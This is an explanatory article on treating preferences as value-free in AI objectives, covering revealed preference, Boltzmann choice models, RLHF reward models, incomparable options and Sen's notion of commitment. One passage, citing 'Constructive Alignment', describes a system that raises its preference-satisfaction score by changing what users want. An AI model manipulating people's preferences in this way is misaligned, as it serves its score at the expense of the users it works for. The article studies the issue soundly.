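# Value-free preferences in AI objectives, and whether AI systems can learn people's commitments

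## What does it mean to treat preferences as value-free?

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs an objective that specifies which outcomes are better than others. Designers rarely manage to write one out in full, so they usually have the system infer it from what people choose, how they rate the system's outputs, or what they say they want. Researchers call these methods value learning, although they nearly always produce a set of preferences.

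The value-free preference assumption is that a designer can identify, represent and satisfy people's preferences without judging their content or the reasons behind them. On this view, a customer's preference for chicken over lentils is a fact to find out and act on, like a shoe size. Critics object that preferences depend on values, and that people also have commitments, which are promises, principles or resolutions that they take to settle what to do, even when they would otherwise prefer something else. The assumption came to AI from economics, along with most of the mathematics used to represent preferences.

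### Orderings, utilities and rewards

A preference ordering is a ranking of options. For example, someone choosing between a chicken wrap, a lentil curry and a cheese sandwich might prefer the wrap to the curry and the curry to the sandwich. The ranking can include ties. Someone who would be equally happy with either of two lunches is indifferent between them.

One of the two conditions economists usually impose on an ordering is completeness, which means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Most people's rankings of lunch options probably meet this condition. But a woman choosing between a job near an ailing parent and a better job abroad may neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. If she considered them equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer that job, but it doesn't. Philosophers call this relation between the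 options incomparability.

Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose someone violates this by preferring a wrap to a curry, the curry to a sandwich, and the sandwich to the wrap. If they had the curry, they would pay a penny to swap it for the wrap, another to swap the wrap for the sandwich, and a third to get the curry back.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. For the orderly diner above, the wrap, curry and sandwich could get 3, 2 and 1 or 300, 2 and 1, since only the order matters. The sizes of the gaps matter when the options are gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences over gambles obey a few further axioms, that person ranks gambles by their expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. With utilities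 of 3, 2 and 1, the diner is indifferent between getting the curry for sure and a coin toss between the wrap and the sandwich, but with 300, 2 and 1, the diner prefers the coin toss.

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from a person's choices. A shopper has £10 to spend on apples at £1 each and loaves at £2 each. She buys six apples and two loaves, although she could have bought two apples and four loaves for the same money. An economist concludes that she prefers the first basket to the second.

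A reward function is machine learning's counterpart to a utility function. It assigns numbers to states or actions, and engineers train or program a system to maximise the sum of those numbers over time. A delivery robot might get 10 points for handing over a meal and lose 1 for every minute on the road. A four-minute route then totals 6 and a seven-minute route totals 3, so a robot that maximises reward takes the shorter one.

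### Choice with mistakes in it

People slip. A diner who prefers the curry sometimes grabs the sandwich, and a method that took every choice as the best available would go wrong at the first slip. The usual remedy is a model called Boltzmann-rational choice (the name comes from a distribution in statistical mechanics), which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning:

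P(c) ∝ exp(β·U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and U(c) is the utility of c, or its expected utility where the outcome is uncertain. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": to get actual probabilities, one works out exp(β·U) for every option and divides each result by the total. The parameter β sets how tightly utility governs choice. For two lunches whose utilities differ by one unit, the formula gives these chances of picking the better one:

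| β | Chance of choosing the better lunch |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option.

Utility and β enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. The odds between any two options depend on the utilities of those two, not on what other options are available. The model also assumes that every departure from the best option is noise, and that mistakes are rarer when they lose more utility.

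### Maya's lunch, and three things "value-free" can mean

Maya has resolved on moral grounds to stop eating meat. A software assistant orders her lunch. It has a record of 30 orders from menus that included meat, and Maya chose meat in 24 of them. What should it order next?

If engineers treat the orders as evidence of what Maya prefers, and think the assistant should satisfy her preferences, they will probably have it order meat, though how much 24 orders out of 30 can establish depends on further assumptions about how she chooses. They might add that they have passed no judgement on Maya or on meat, and that their method is value-free. "Value-free" could mean at least three things here. The names used for them below are not standard terms in economics or AI.

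The content claim is that any consistent ordering is as acceptable as any other. Completeness and transitivity restrict the structure of a ranking but not its content. A ranking can meet both conditions whether it puts lentils above chicken, puts chicken above lentils, or sorts lunches by how much the animal suffered, in either direction. Maya thinks it is right to rank meatless lunches first, but under the content claim that does not make her ranking more acceptable than any other consistent one.

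The reasons claim is that a preference ordering needs no reasons. Maya might prefer lentils to beef for the sake of the animals, because her doctor told her to eat them instead, or because she dislikes the taste of beef. A utility function represents her preference as the same inequality in all three cases. A designer can accept this claim without the content claim by refusing to serve certain preferences, such as a preference for humiliating other people, while still storing the rest as rankings without reasons.

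The observer claim is that someone can infer a person's preference ranking from their behaviour without making a value judgement. If it is true, a vegetarian and a butcher who both looked through Maya's 30 orders would write down the same ranking. This is a claim about evidence, and it could be false even if the other two claims were true. Maya might have a ranking that rests on no reasons and is as good as any other, but an observer might still have to decide which orders were lapses before they could infer it.

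The full assumption requires all three claims. A system that identifies preferences from a log relies on the observer claim. Once its designers store the result as a bare ranking and try to satisfy whatever ranking appears, they also rely on the other two.

### From demand curves to reward models

The classic statement of neutrality about ends comes from the British economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. Robbins defined economics as the study of behaviour under scarcity, where people have several ends and not enough means for all of them. He argued that economics is therefore neutral between ends: "The ends may be noble or they may be base." He imagined a community of pleasure-seekers whom a preacher like Savonarola converts to asceticism. Economists can describe the community afterwards using the same categories as before. The rent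 of vineyards falls, the rent of quarries that supply stone for churches rises, and "all that has happened is that the demand schedules have changed." In these terms, a moral conversion such as Maya's would be a change in demand, just as a new fondness for lentils would be.

Robbins wrote that economists do not discuss why people attach particular values to particular things, which is a question for psychologists or perhaps physiologists. As far as economic analysis needs the word "rational", he took it to mean only "consistent", and he gave the transitivity of preference as his example. In *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, Scarantino calls this conception of a value-free economics the fundamental legacy of Robbins's essay and reports that economists today accept it widely, though not universally.

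Robbins accepted only part of the observer claim. He held that an economist can record people's valuations without endorsing them, since they belong to the people under study and are not "judgments of value by the observer". But he denied that the economist can learn them from outward behaviour alone. He called behaviourism a "queer cult" and argued that nobody can define an end, or a choice, purely in terms of external data. For example, what people pay today depends on what they expect prices to do tomorrow, and nobody can observe an expectation.

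His neutrality was also a rule for explaining things. An economist can report that vineyard rents have fallen without judging whether wine is good, but a lunch assistant has to choose what to order. A designer who makes it satisfy whatever ranking it infers has moved from describing people's ends neutrally to serving them neutrally, and an argument about descriptive science does not justify that move.

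The behavioural account of preference starts with Paul Samuelson's *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938). By then, economists had given up utility as a psychological quantity and worked with indifference curves, which join up the baskets of goods that a person ranks equally. Samuelson complained that even this theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He saw no more reason to trust introspection about the slope of an indifference curve than about how utility behaves. He proposed to start from purchases instead. If a shopper buys six apples and two loaves when she could have bought two apples and four loaves, she should not buy the second basket at other prices when she can afford the first. Such conditions refer only to prices and quantities. By 1948 he was calling the approach revealed preference.

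Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviewed what Samuelson wrote as a doctoral student at Harvard and found that from about the middle of 1938 he advocated ordinal utility, in which only the ranking matters. The textbook picture of him as a behaviourist out to abolish utility is therefore too simple. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that revealed preference was a broad programme containing several sharply different theories. So AI researchers did not inherit a settled doctrine from economics. Robbins supplied the neutrality about ends but opposed the behavioural method, and the economists who developed that method disagreed about its purpose.

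In AI the two came together in inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for good behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell started with behaviour assumed to be optimal and searched for the reward function. They wanted to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to work out what a natural system is optimising. Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, including the useless one that gives zero everywhere, so they first characterised the whole set. Learning the reward function seemed better than copying the behaviour because the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as they put it in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. For example, a system that has learned what a driver is trying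 to achieve can drive on roads the driver never used.

Later researchers dropped the requirement that the demonstrator be perfect. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the maximum causal entropy version the most popular formulation of the method. Roughly, it selects the account of the demonstrator's choices that assumes the least while still fitting what the demonstrator did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that similar reasoning is also one of the standard justifications for the Boltzmann formula.

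Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which engineers use to train chat assistants, relies on comparisons instead of demonstrations. A language model produces two responses to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r. They typically assume that the rater picks response A over response B with probability exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), which is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. Under this assumption, if the scores differ by 2, the rater picks the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Finally, the engineers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

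The reasons claim fits this procedure well because the formula does not include a rater's reason for a choice. The content claim fits it less well, since developers commonly tell raters what to look for, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and that instruction is already a value judgement about which preferences the system should learn.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise the general outlook, call it "preferentist". They break it into four theses: that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences; that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility; that an AI system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences; and that one aligned with many people satisfies their preferences in aggregate. They present these as a cluster of views and think that most approaches to alignment assume two or more of them. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*,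 a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) writes that in practice, developers of most widely used AI systems assume, openly or tacitly, that a system which behaves in line with human preferences will also behave in line with human values.

### How often alignment researchers say what they mean by values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common the outlook is. They started with four highly cited papers on training language models and other systems from human feedback, then used a scholarly database to collect the 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94.

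Five authors coded the papers, with two reading each one. They used a rubric of 13 questions drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology, most of which offered two answers plus "not applicable". The team had assumed that papers on value alignment would engage with values, so they added the question of whether a paper defines values at all only after a first pass through the sample.

Most of the papers (79%) neither define nor describe what they mean by values; at most about 20 do. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, and principles do in 9%. Most papers use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly (87%), treat values as measurable (90%), and do not specify whose values they mean (91%).

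It seems safe to conclude that most of these papers don't define values, but not to rely on the exact percentage. The two readers agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but two people each answering "no" at random in 79% of cases would agree about 67% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), is only 0.221. Agreement was better on preferences versus principles, at 85.5% with a kappa of 0.467. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures in their table average about 70%.

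The choice of starting papers matters more. All four concern learning from human feedback, so a collection of papers that cite them will include many methods that use preferences by design. Smart and colleagues say the 87% is unsurprising, because utility maximisation is part of how such training works, and they do not claim that the sample is complete. The figures describe influential work on one family of methods up to 2024, and are weak evidence about alignment research as a whole.

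Some researchers in that family have been careful to distinguish preferences from values. Smart and colleagues quote one of the four starting papers, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The paper says its procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's own labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

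## Why do critics say that preferences depend on values?

Some critics of value-free preferences argue that a person's values can leave her with no preference between two options, so no complete ranking describes her preferences correctly. Others accept that people have rankings, but object that a ranking leaves out the reasons for it, or argue that a system should refuse to act on some rankings.

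### Theresa and the two swaps

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, imagined himself torn between a life of religious self-denial and a life of sensual pleasure, a dilemma he took from Pascal. He used the example again in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), but there the person facing the choice is a woman named Theresa.

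Theresa knows that if she chose the sensual life, she would prefer one suitor to another who is slightly plainer and less responsive. Call life with the first suitor x, life with the second y, and the ascetic life z. She prefers x to y, but she has no preference between x and z, or between y and z, because she hasn't yet decided what sort of person to be.

Standard decision theory does not allow this combination. Write P for "is preferred to". Theresa has no trouble with the familiar rule that P is transitive, but the theory also requires the absence of preference to be transitive:

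if not xPz, and not zPy, then not xPy.

Theresa does not prefer x to z or z to y, so by this rule she should not prefer x to y, but she does. Putnam suspected that people who had never studied decision theory would not think of the rule as a requirement of rationality.

A decision theorist can defend the rule with two swaps. Suppose Theresa is about to get x, and the theorist gives her z instead. Complaining would mean she preferred x to z after all, so she keeps quiet. The theorist then says z has become inconvenient and gives her y. Complaining now would mean she preferred z to y, so she keeps quiet again. She ends up with y, which she likes less than x, even though she consented to each swap.

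Putnam replied that Theresa can object to the first swap without preferring x to z. She wants either a sensual or an ascetic life, provided she has chosen it freely. A theorist who picks for her does not give her what she wants. She could object just as reasonably if the theorist took away z and gave her x, so her objection does not reveal a ranking of the two lives.

An economist who heard this argument told Putnam that Theresa's concern to make the decision herself was irrational. The economist reasoned that either something in her already determines what she will choose, in which case she has a preference without knowing it, or accidents of her environment will determine it, in which case she might as well toss a coin. Putnam doubted that something counts as an existing preference just because it will eventually cause a choice. To answer the point about the coin, he imagined Theresa as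 a doctor choosing between a lucrative specialist practice and work in a very poor community in India. She wants to be able to give reasons for her choice that she sincerely accepts. People can toss a coin to decide whether to go to the cinema, but not to decide whether to be convinced that going would be irresponsible. If Theresa chose India by tossing a coin, she would lack the reasons that were supposed to make that life her own.

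Putnam also pointed out that the economist had stopped being neutral about ends. Preference theory is meant to accept any consistent set of ends, but the economist judged one of them by calling Theresa's wish for autonomy irrational. This defended completeness but gave up the content claim. Putnam's objection seems right, but it applies only to opponents who call her wish irrational. A more careful opponent can accept the wish and try to include it in the ranking.

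### Can the modeller add autonomy to the options?

The more careful opponent distinguishes between a life that Theresa chooses, such as an ascetic one, and the same life picked for her by somebody else. She prefers the chosen version of either life to the imposed version. The theorist's first swap then replaces a chosen x with an imposed z, which she ranks lower, so she can refuse the swap without violating any axiom.

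Putnam rejected this move in his lecture, calling autonomy "the one value that cannot itself be represented as just one more 'commodity'". In the later book he came close to making it himself when he wrote that being selected by Theresa is an essential part of each alternative.

Including autonomy in a utility function does give a system that maximises the function a reason to let people choose for themselves. For example, the function might give 10 to a life that someone has chosen and 2 to the same life when another person imposes it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wants AI systems to learn human preferences, similarly treats autonomy as something people already prefer. Asked in the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* whether his approach would eliminate human autonomy, he answers that human beings do not want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a properly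 designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie someone's shoelaces.

However, it doesn't make Theresa's preferences complete. She still has no preference between a sensual life she chooses and an ascetic life she chooses, and she isn't indifferent between them either. A modeller who assigns numbers to the two has to make up a comparison she hasn't made.

If modellers can add any feature they like to the description of an option, the axioms become very easy to satisfy. Suppose a diner pays a few pennies each time to swap one lunch for another, and ends up with the lunch he started with. His preferences look inconsistent, but a modeller can remove the inconsistency by saying that a curry after a sandwich is a different option from a curry at the start. To prevent this, modellers have to make a value judgement about which differences between options it is reasonable to care about.

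Putnam's answer also has a gap, because it deals only with swaps that someone imposes on Theresa. She could freely make both swaps herself, trading x for z, since she doesn't prefer x to z, and then z for y. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Having given up x, she would refuse y, which is worse. But her choice between y and z would then depend on what she gave up earlier, which will bother anyone who thinks that only the options still available should matter.

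Theresa may not need the rule. In a note, Putnam wrote that accepting the reasons for the religious life involves rejecting the reasons for the sensual life as simply wrong. If she had chosen z that way, she would now prefer it to y and turn down the second trade. Putnam was replying to the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who thought Theresa could see good reasons for both lives before choosing and then act on one set. Putnam agreed that some choices work this way, perhaps including the doctor's.

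The argument counts against the claim that a rational person must have a single complete ranking, but it doesn't show that preferences are useless. As Putnam himself noted, Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, and by the mid-1970s economists had proved, without assuming completeness or transitivity, that markets can reach equilibrium.

### The small-improvement test

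The usual test for incomparability is to improve one option slightly, as with the higher salary for the job abroad, and see whether that settles the choice. If A and B were equally good, then A+, a slightly better version of A, would be better than B. In Theresa's case, A is life with the plainer suitor, A+ is life with the more attractive suitor, and B is the ascetic life. She has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B, so A and B are incomparable rather than equally good.

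In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) applies the test to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and looking after his elderly mother. If the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war effort than he had thought, he would probably still be torn.

Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers explain all such cases by ignorance. On this view, the student doesn't know which option is better, and a small improvement is too small to settle his doubts. Wang thinks the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict exactly what each option would bring. The test can't settle this, because he would stay torn under either explanation. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experimental work by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as showing that people do have incomplete preferences.

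### Why an optimiser can't tell incomparable from equal

Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers cannot recognise when options are incomparable. Such agents can combine several objectives in two main ways, and Wang thinks both fail.

Scalarised optimisation multiplies the score on each objective by a weight and adds up the results. The planning software in a self-driving car does this when it scores possible paths for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the resulting weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

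Wang's own example of a low-stakes hard choice is a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. Lisbon is cheaper and Barcelona has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for affordability and 5 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 5 and 8. Suppose also that a small discount raises Lisbon's affordability to 8.2. The totals depend on the weights as follows, with whatever weight affordability doesn't get going to architecture:

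| Weight on affordability | Lisbon | Lisbon with discount | Barcelona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 6.20 | 6.28 | 6.80 |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 6.60 | 6.50 |
| 0.6 | 6.80 | 6.92 | 6.20 |

A system that uses a weight of 0.5 gives the cities equal scores, then ranks Lisbon higher once the discount appears. Any tie will break in this way. Because the system scores each city with a single number, it can only rank one above the other or tie them, so it cannot represent a traveller who is still undecided after the discount.

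Pareto optimisation doesn't use weights. It discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It therefore keeps both cities, with or without the discount. But it also keeps both options in many cases where the choice is easy. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, because only the second gives you cake. The method also can't show whether two options are equally good. It keeps both a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or unable to compare them.

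Wang suggests giving the system several sets of weights and letting it form a preference only when they all rank the same option first. Of the weights 0.4 and 0.6 in the table, one ranks Barcelona first and the other Lisbon, both before and after the discount, so the system marks the choice as hard. If Lisbon's affordability rose to 10, both would rank Lisbon first. This method passes the small-improvement test, which suggests that the limitation comes from using a single score rather than from optimisation, since the system still optimises under each set of weights.

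The remedy makes the opposite mistake, treating some cases of indifference as hard choices. With two objectives, options can tie under two different weightings only if they have identical scores on both objectives. The shopper who really is indifferent between the two baskets of fruit would therefore count as facing a hard choice. Somebody also has to decide that 0.4 and 0.6 are acceptable weights and 0.1 is not. Wang says that the weights should reflect the range of permissible trade-offs, but which trade-offs are permissible is a question about values.

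A system that treats incomparable options as equal can fail to share people's values, though in many cases this doesn't matter. Wang describes a group of ethics experts who agree, with complete certainty, that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct. A system that has to use one exact weighting does not share their values, even though the experts have nothing left to disagree about. In other cases, such as choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, tossing a coin seems fine, and Wang accepts that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its driver.

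It also matters for learning from choices. If Wang books Lisbon, it could be because Wang prefers it, picked arbitrarily, or started with no preference and formed one by thinking about it. The booking looks the same in all three cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models how someone chooses between options she can't compare. She first rules out the options she ranks below others, then settles the trade-off with a weight drawn at random from around some average. If that average were 0.5, she would choose each of two such cities about half the time. A system that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice would conclude from this that she finds them equally good.

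Wang's argument is less convincing for large language models, which can say that a choice is hard. Wang replies that language models, even those that act directly, are playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text. But an agent that books a flight has ended up with one city, whatever mechanism produced the booking, and its user may want to know whether it first identified the choice as hard. Wang is more convincing in pointing out that economic studies of how language models choose assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they could not have detected incomparability.

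People sometimes resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they have a preference, and better weights wouldn't enable an AI system to do this. Wang thinks that Sartre's student would remake himself by deliberating in this way, and Putnam said much the same about Theresa, who was deciding who to be. According to Wang, no current AI system can revise its own objectives like this. Wang is unsure whether anyone should build one that can, since it might adopt objectives its users don't want.

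### Preferences as the product of reasons

Even when someone has a clear preference, it may not contain enough information to act on, because the right choice can depend on the reason for the preference. Suppose Maya now prefers lentils to beef, and her lunch assistant finds a plant-based burger that tastes exactly like beef. If she avoids beef for the sake of the animals, she may well want the burger, but if she dislikes the taste of beef, she won't. If her doctor told her to avoid beef, whether she wants the burger depends on what is in it.

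Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generalise this point. They call preference a thin concept, because it means only that one option is better than another. It doesn't specify whether "better" means that the person tends to choose the option, likes it more, or judges it best all things considered. Concepts such as honesty, beauty and health are thick, which means that they both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a colleague honest describes how she behaves and also approves of it. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons, which they often state using thick concepts, and that a system that learns only the preferences will generalise badly to new options.

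Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in the reply that a utility function can take honesty and health as inputs and give each a weight, but they don't think this is enough. Many such concepts are hard to reduce to measurable features. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made that easier. A weighted sum also assumes that people can always trade one value off against another, an assumption that incomparability calls into question.

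They propose modelling human decisions in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy, with a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose a journalist faces this choice.

In the evaluation stage, she considers the options separately under each concept that matters to her. Political freedom favours staying, and material security favours leaving. Honesty also favours staying if the newspapers abroad would expect her to leave things out. To work this out, she needs some understanding of when an omission is a deception.

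In the commensuration stage, she tries to combine these verdicts. She might decide that her family must have enough money for rent and medicine, and that above this minimum only freedom and honesty matter. If staying would leave them below the minimum, emigrating ranks above staying. In other circumstances, she might combine the same values differently or find no trade-off she can accept. If no trade-off is acceptable to her, the two options remain unranked in the model.

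In the decision stage, she acts on whatever ranking she has. If the ranking is complete, she takes the best option. If it has gaps, she needs another way to choose among the options that no other option beats.

Suppose that she emigrates, and a year later a newspaper at home offers her a job. The job would pay less than she earns abroad but enough to cover the rent and the medicine. A system that had recorded only that she prefers security to freedom might advise her to stay abroad, while one that had learned about the minimum would advise her to go home.

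This is a research framework, not an established theory of how people decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since people can also act out of habit. The extra detail also makes the model harder to learn, because many combinations of concepts and trade-offs could explain the journalist's move. The researchers concede that decisions alone may reveal too little about the concepts behind them, and suggest that language models could provide some of the missing information because they have learned from text how people use words like "honest".

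### Preferences that a system perhaps shouldn't satisfy

Theresa's problem is a gap in her ranking, but even a ranking that is complete, transitive and well understood can be a bad guide to what a system should do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, gives three reasons why an AI system shouldn't simply follow revealed preferences.

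People sometimes prefer things that harm them. They may not know about the harm, be addicted, or give far too much weight to the present. Some people want to hurt themselves. A system that learned from a gambler's behaviour could conclude that he wants more chances to gamble.

Many people also have preferences about what their neighbours do in private, including their sex lives, and some want to see others fail painfully. A system that gives these preferences the same weight as any others may restrict the freedom of people who have done nothing wrong.

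Finally, people adapt to bad circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than someone who grew up with more. A woman whom employers have always rejected for skilled work may stop applying for it. A system that inferred her preferences from her applications would show her more unskilled jobs and help preserve the discrimination that shaped those preferences.

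*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the worry about adaptation to AI systems. If people form some of their preferences while using a system, the system can score well on preference satisfaction by changing what they want, so a high score doesn't show that it served them.

One remedy is to follow the preferences that people would have if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel thinks this would remove many errors. It would correct the preferences of a gambler who has misunderstood the odds, but not those of someone who knows the odds and wants to ruin himself, or of someone who knows exactly how much his neighbour will suffer and looks forward to it. Hume argued that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end. A stronger conception of rationality would count some ends as irrational, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. But Gabriel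 points out that philosophers disagree about whether rationality covers ends, and about which ends it would rule out.

Gabriel's objections count against the content claim, but they don't show that a system should override people whenever their preferences look unwise. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, goes much further. It holds that even coherent and legitimate preferences often make societies work badly, and it proposes a non-negotiable floor that would rule out a vast array of preferences people actually have. Somebody would have to decide where to set that floor, and people whose preferences it excluded might reasonably question the decision-maker's authority.

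### The case for thin preferences

One of the best arguments for leaving values out is that a designer who stores only rankings doesn't have to decide whether Maya's reasons are good ones. Critics sometimes accuse Russell of wanting to build a single set of values into machines. According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replies that nobody he knows in alignment believes in such a set. He considers the most common misunderstanding of his work to be that he wants to install his own idealised value system. He wants machines to learn what different people prefer. This seems like the right attitude for ordinary requests. A lunch assistant that questioned users about why they chose soup would be intrusive, and it would be worse if it also graded their reasons.

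Thin preferences are also practical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that utility and reward functions are useful largely because they are compact. A list of every comparison a person would make between possible futures would be impossibly long, and would give no guidance about futures that weren't on it. A short formula covers those unlisted cases. Gabriel adds that a system can observe behaviour, and that by learning from it the system can respond to people in real time. A hypothesis about preferences can also be tested against what a person chooses next. It is harder to see what observation would refute the claim that the journalist values honesty.

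The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2024) offers a different defence in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, arguing that preferences in economics are, and ought to be, judgements about which option is better, all things considered. If so, a person's preferences already reflect their values. Maya's concern for animals, her taste for chicken and her resolution would all contribute to a single ranking, and a system that satisfied that ranking would take all of them into account. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, disputes this account and argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats preferences as comparative evaluations that concern matters of value.

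However, these advantages belong to different notions of preference. Claims about preferences are easy to test if preferences are patterns in what people choose. Preferences plausibly include everything a person cares about if they are instead considered judgements. Hausman doesn't think such patterns and judgements are the same, and calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". This matters for AI because, as Smart and colleagues point out, the practice of training language models on human preferences instead of values comes from that theory.

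Maya's lunch orders show that she prefers meat if a preference is a pattern of choice, but she may well prefer lentils if it is a considered judgement. Theresa hasn't yet reached a judgement for anyone to discover. Sen thought that a single ranking was not enough to describe a person like Maya, who also has views about which ranking she would like to have.

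## How do commitments and higher-order rankings differ from ordinary preferences?

Economists usually give a person one preference ordering and take it to show what is in her interests, how well off she is, what she thinks people should do, and what she will choose. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen doubted that one ordering could do all this. He wrote that someone with a single ordering might choose consistently, but must be "a bit of a fool" if she has no use for the distinctions between these things.

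Maya likes the taste of chicken, but thinking about how the bird lived spoils some of the pleasure. She also believes that eating meat is wrong, but usually orders it anyway. A ranking of lunches could match her tastes, her welfare, her principles or her usual order, but no single ranking matches all four.

Economists can hide the problem by defining "preferred" as "chosen". By that definition, anyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility. Sen pointed out that this is as true of an altruist or a class-conscious militant as of an egoist, so it doesn't show whether any of them is selfish.

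### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. In sympathy, their welfare affects your own. In commitment, you act even though you don't expect to be better off for it. If hearing about torture makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment.

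He illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair. Asked which apple he would have taken himself, he says the small one, of course, and the second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because the other boy's pleasure pleased him, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he ought to. (It might also suggest that he was never going to take the small one.)

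Sympathy fits fairly easily into standard theory, as Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, note. A modeller only has to let one person's utility depend on how others are doing. Suppose Maya can have a fried wrap made with factory-farmed chicken, a salad with free-range chicken, or a lentil curry. With some invented scores, her welfare might work out like this:

| Lunch | Taste | Discomfort about the animal | Welfare |
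| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fried chicken wrap | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Free-range chicken salad | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Lentil curry | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When she takes sympathy into account, the wrap drops from first place to last, but a chicken dish still ranks first because eating the free-range bird hardly bothers her. Her principle forbids eating the bird whether or not it bothers her, so when she follows the principle, the curry ranks first.

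A person can feel sympathy without acting on it. If Maya feels happier when she reads that a farmer has opened the hens' cages, she feels what Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, calls contemplative sympathy. In active sympathy, she helps the hens herself and feels better because they are better off. Sen called behaviour based on sympathy egoistic "in an important sense", since it can serve a person's own utility. But Peacock argues that Maya need not be acting to maximise her own welfare. She may be trying to help the hens and feel better as a by-product.

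Commitment is harder to define. Sen first defined it as choosing an act that you expect to leave you worse off than another available act. Maya meets this definition if she orders the curry even though she expects that the salad would make her happier. But if she starts to feel so guilty after eating chicken that the curry becomes the better lunch for her, she no longer meets the definition, although she takes her principle at least as seriously as before.

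He therefore offered a wider definition that also covers someone who does what is best for her, but would have done the same in at least one situation where it wasn't. Maya meets this definition if she would have ordered the curry even without the guilt. He admitted that this can be hard to establish, even about oneself, because people don't always know what they would do if things were different.

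Peacock concludes that a choice is committed because of the person's reason for it, whatever effect she expects it to have on her welfare. Peter and Schmid similarly describe commitment as having a motive unrelated to the person's welfare. This seems closer to what Sen intended than his first definition, which depends on expected welfare. Under that definition, Maya's lunch could stop being a committed choice because the cook had improved the curry.

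On either reading, Sen's concept of commitment is narrower than the ordinary one. A smoker who resolves to quit for his health treats the resolution as settling what he does when he wants a cigarette. This is a commitment in the ordinary sense but not in Sen's, because the smoker makes it for his own welfare. In other respects, Sen's concept is broad. He included religious and political motives, even badly argued ones, and loyalties that extend only to a small group, such as when the few firms in an industry trust one another not to undercut prices.

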